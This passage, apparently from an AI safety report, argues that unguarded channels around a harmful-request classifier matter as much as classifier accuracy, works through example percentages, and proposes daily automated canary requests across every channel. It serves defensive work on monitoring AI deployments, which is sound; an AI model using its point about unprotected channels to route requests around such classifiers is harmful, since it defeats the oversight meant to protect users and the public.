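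Closing a small unprotected channel can matter as much as a large improvement in the classifier. Suppose 2% of harmful attempts go through an unprotected channel, and the classifier stops 95% of the rest. Then 6.9% of attempts succeed. Closing the channel reduces this to 5%, about the same as raising the classifier's block rate from 95% to 97%. If attackers know about the channel, closing it matters far more, because they will all use it.

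Finding such a gap need not take much expert time. Each day, a developer could send a few requests that the classifier should certainly block through every channel, and raise an alarm if any of them gets an answer. With 50 channels and ten requests each, that is 500 automated tests a day. These tests could have revealed within a day that the classifier was off, though they would show almost nothing about whether a skilled attacker could beat it. A developer that concentrates on a few categories therefore has reason to cover its channels evenly, but it needs a complete list of them to do so.
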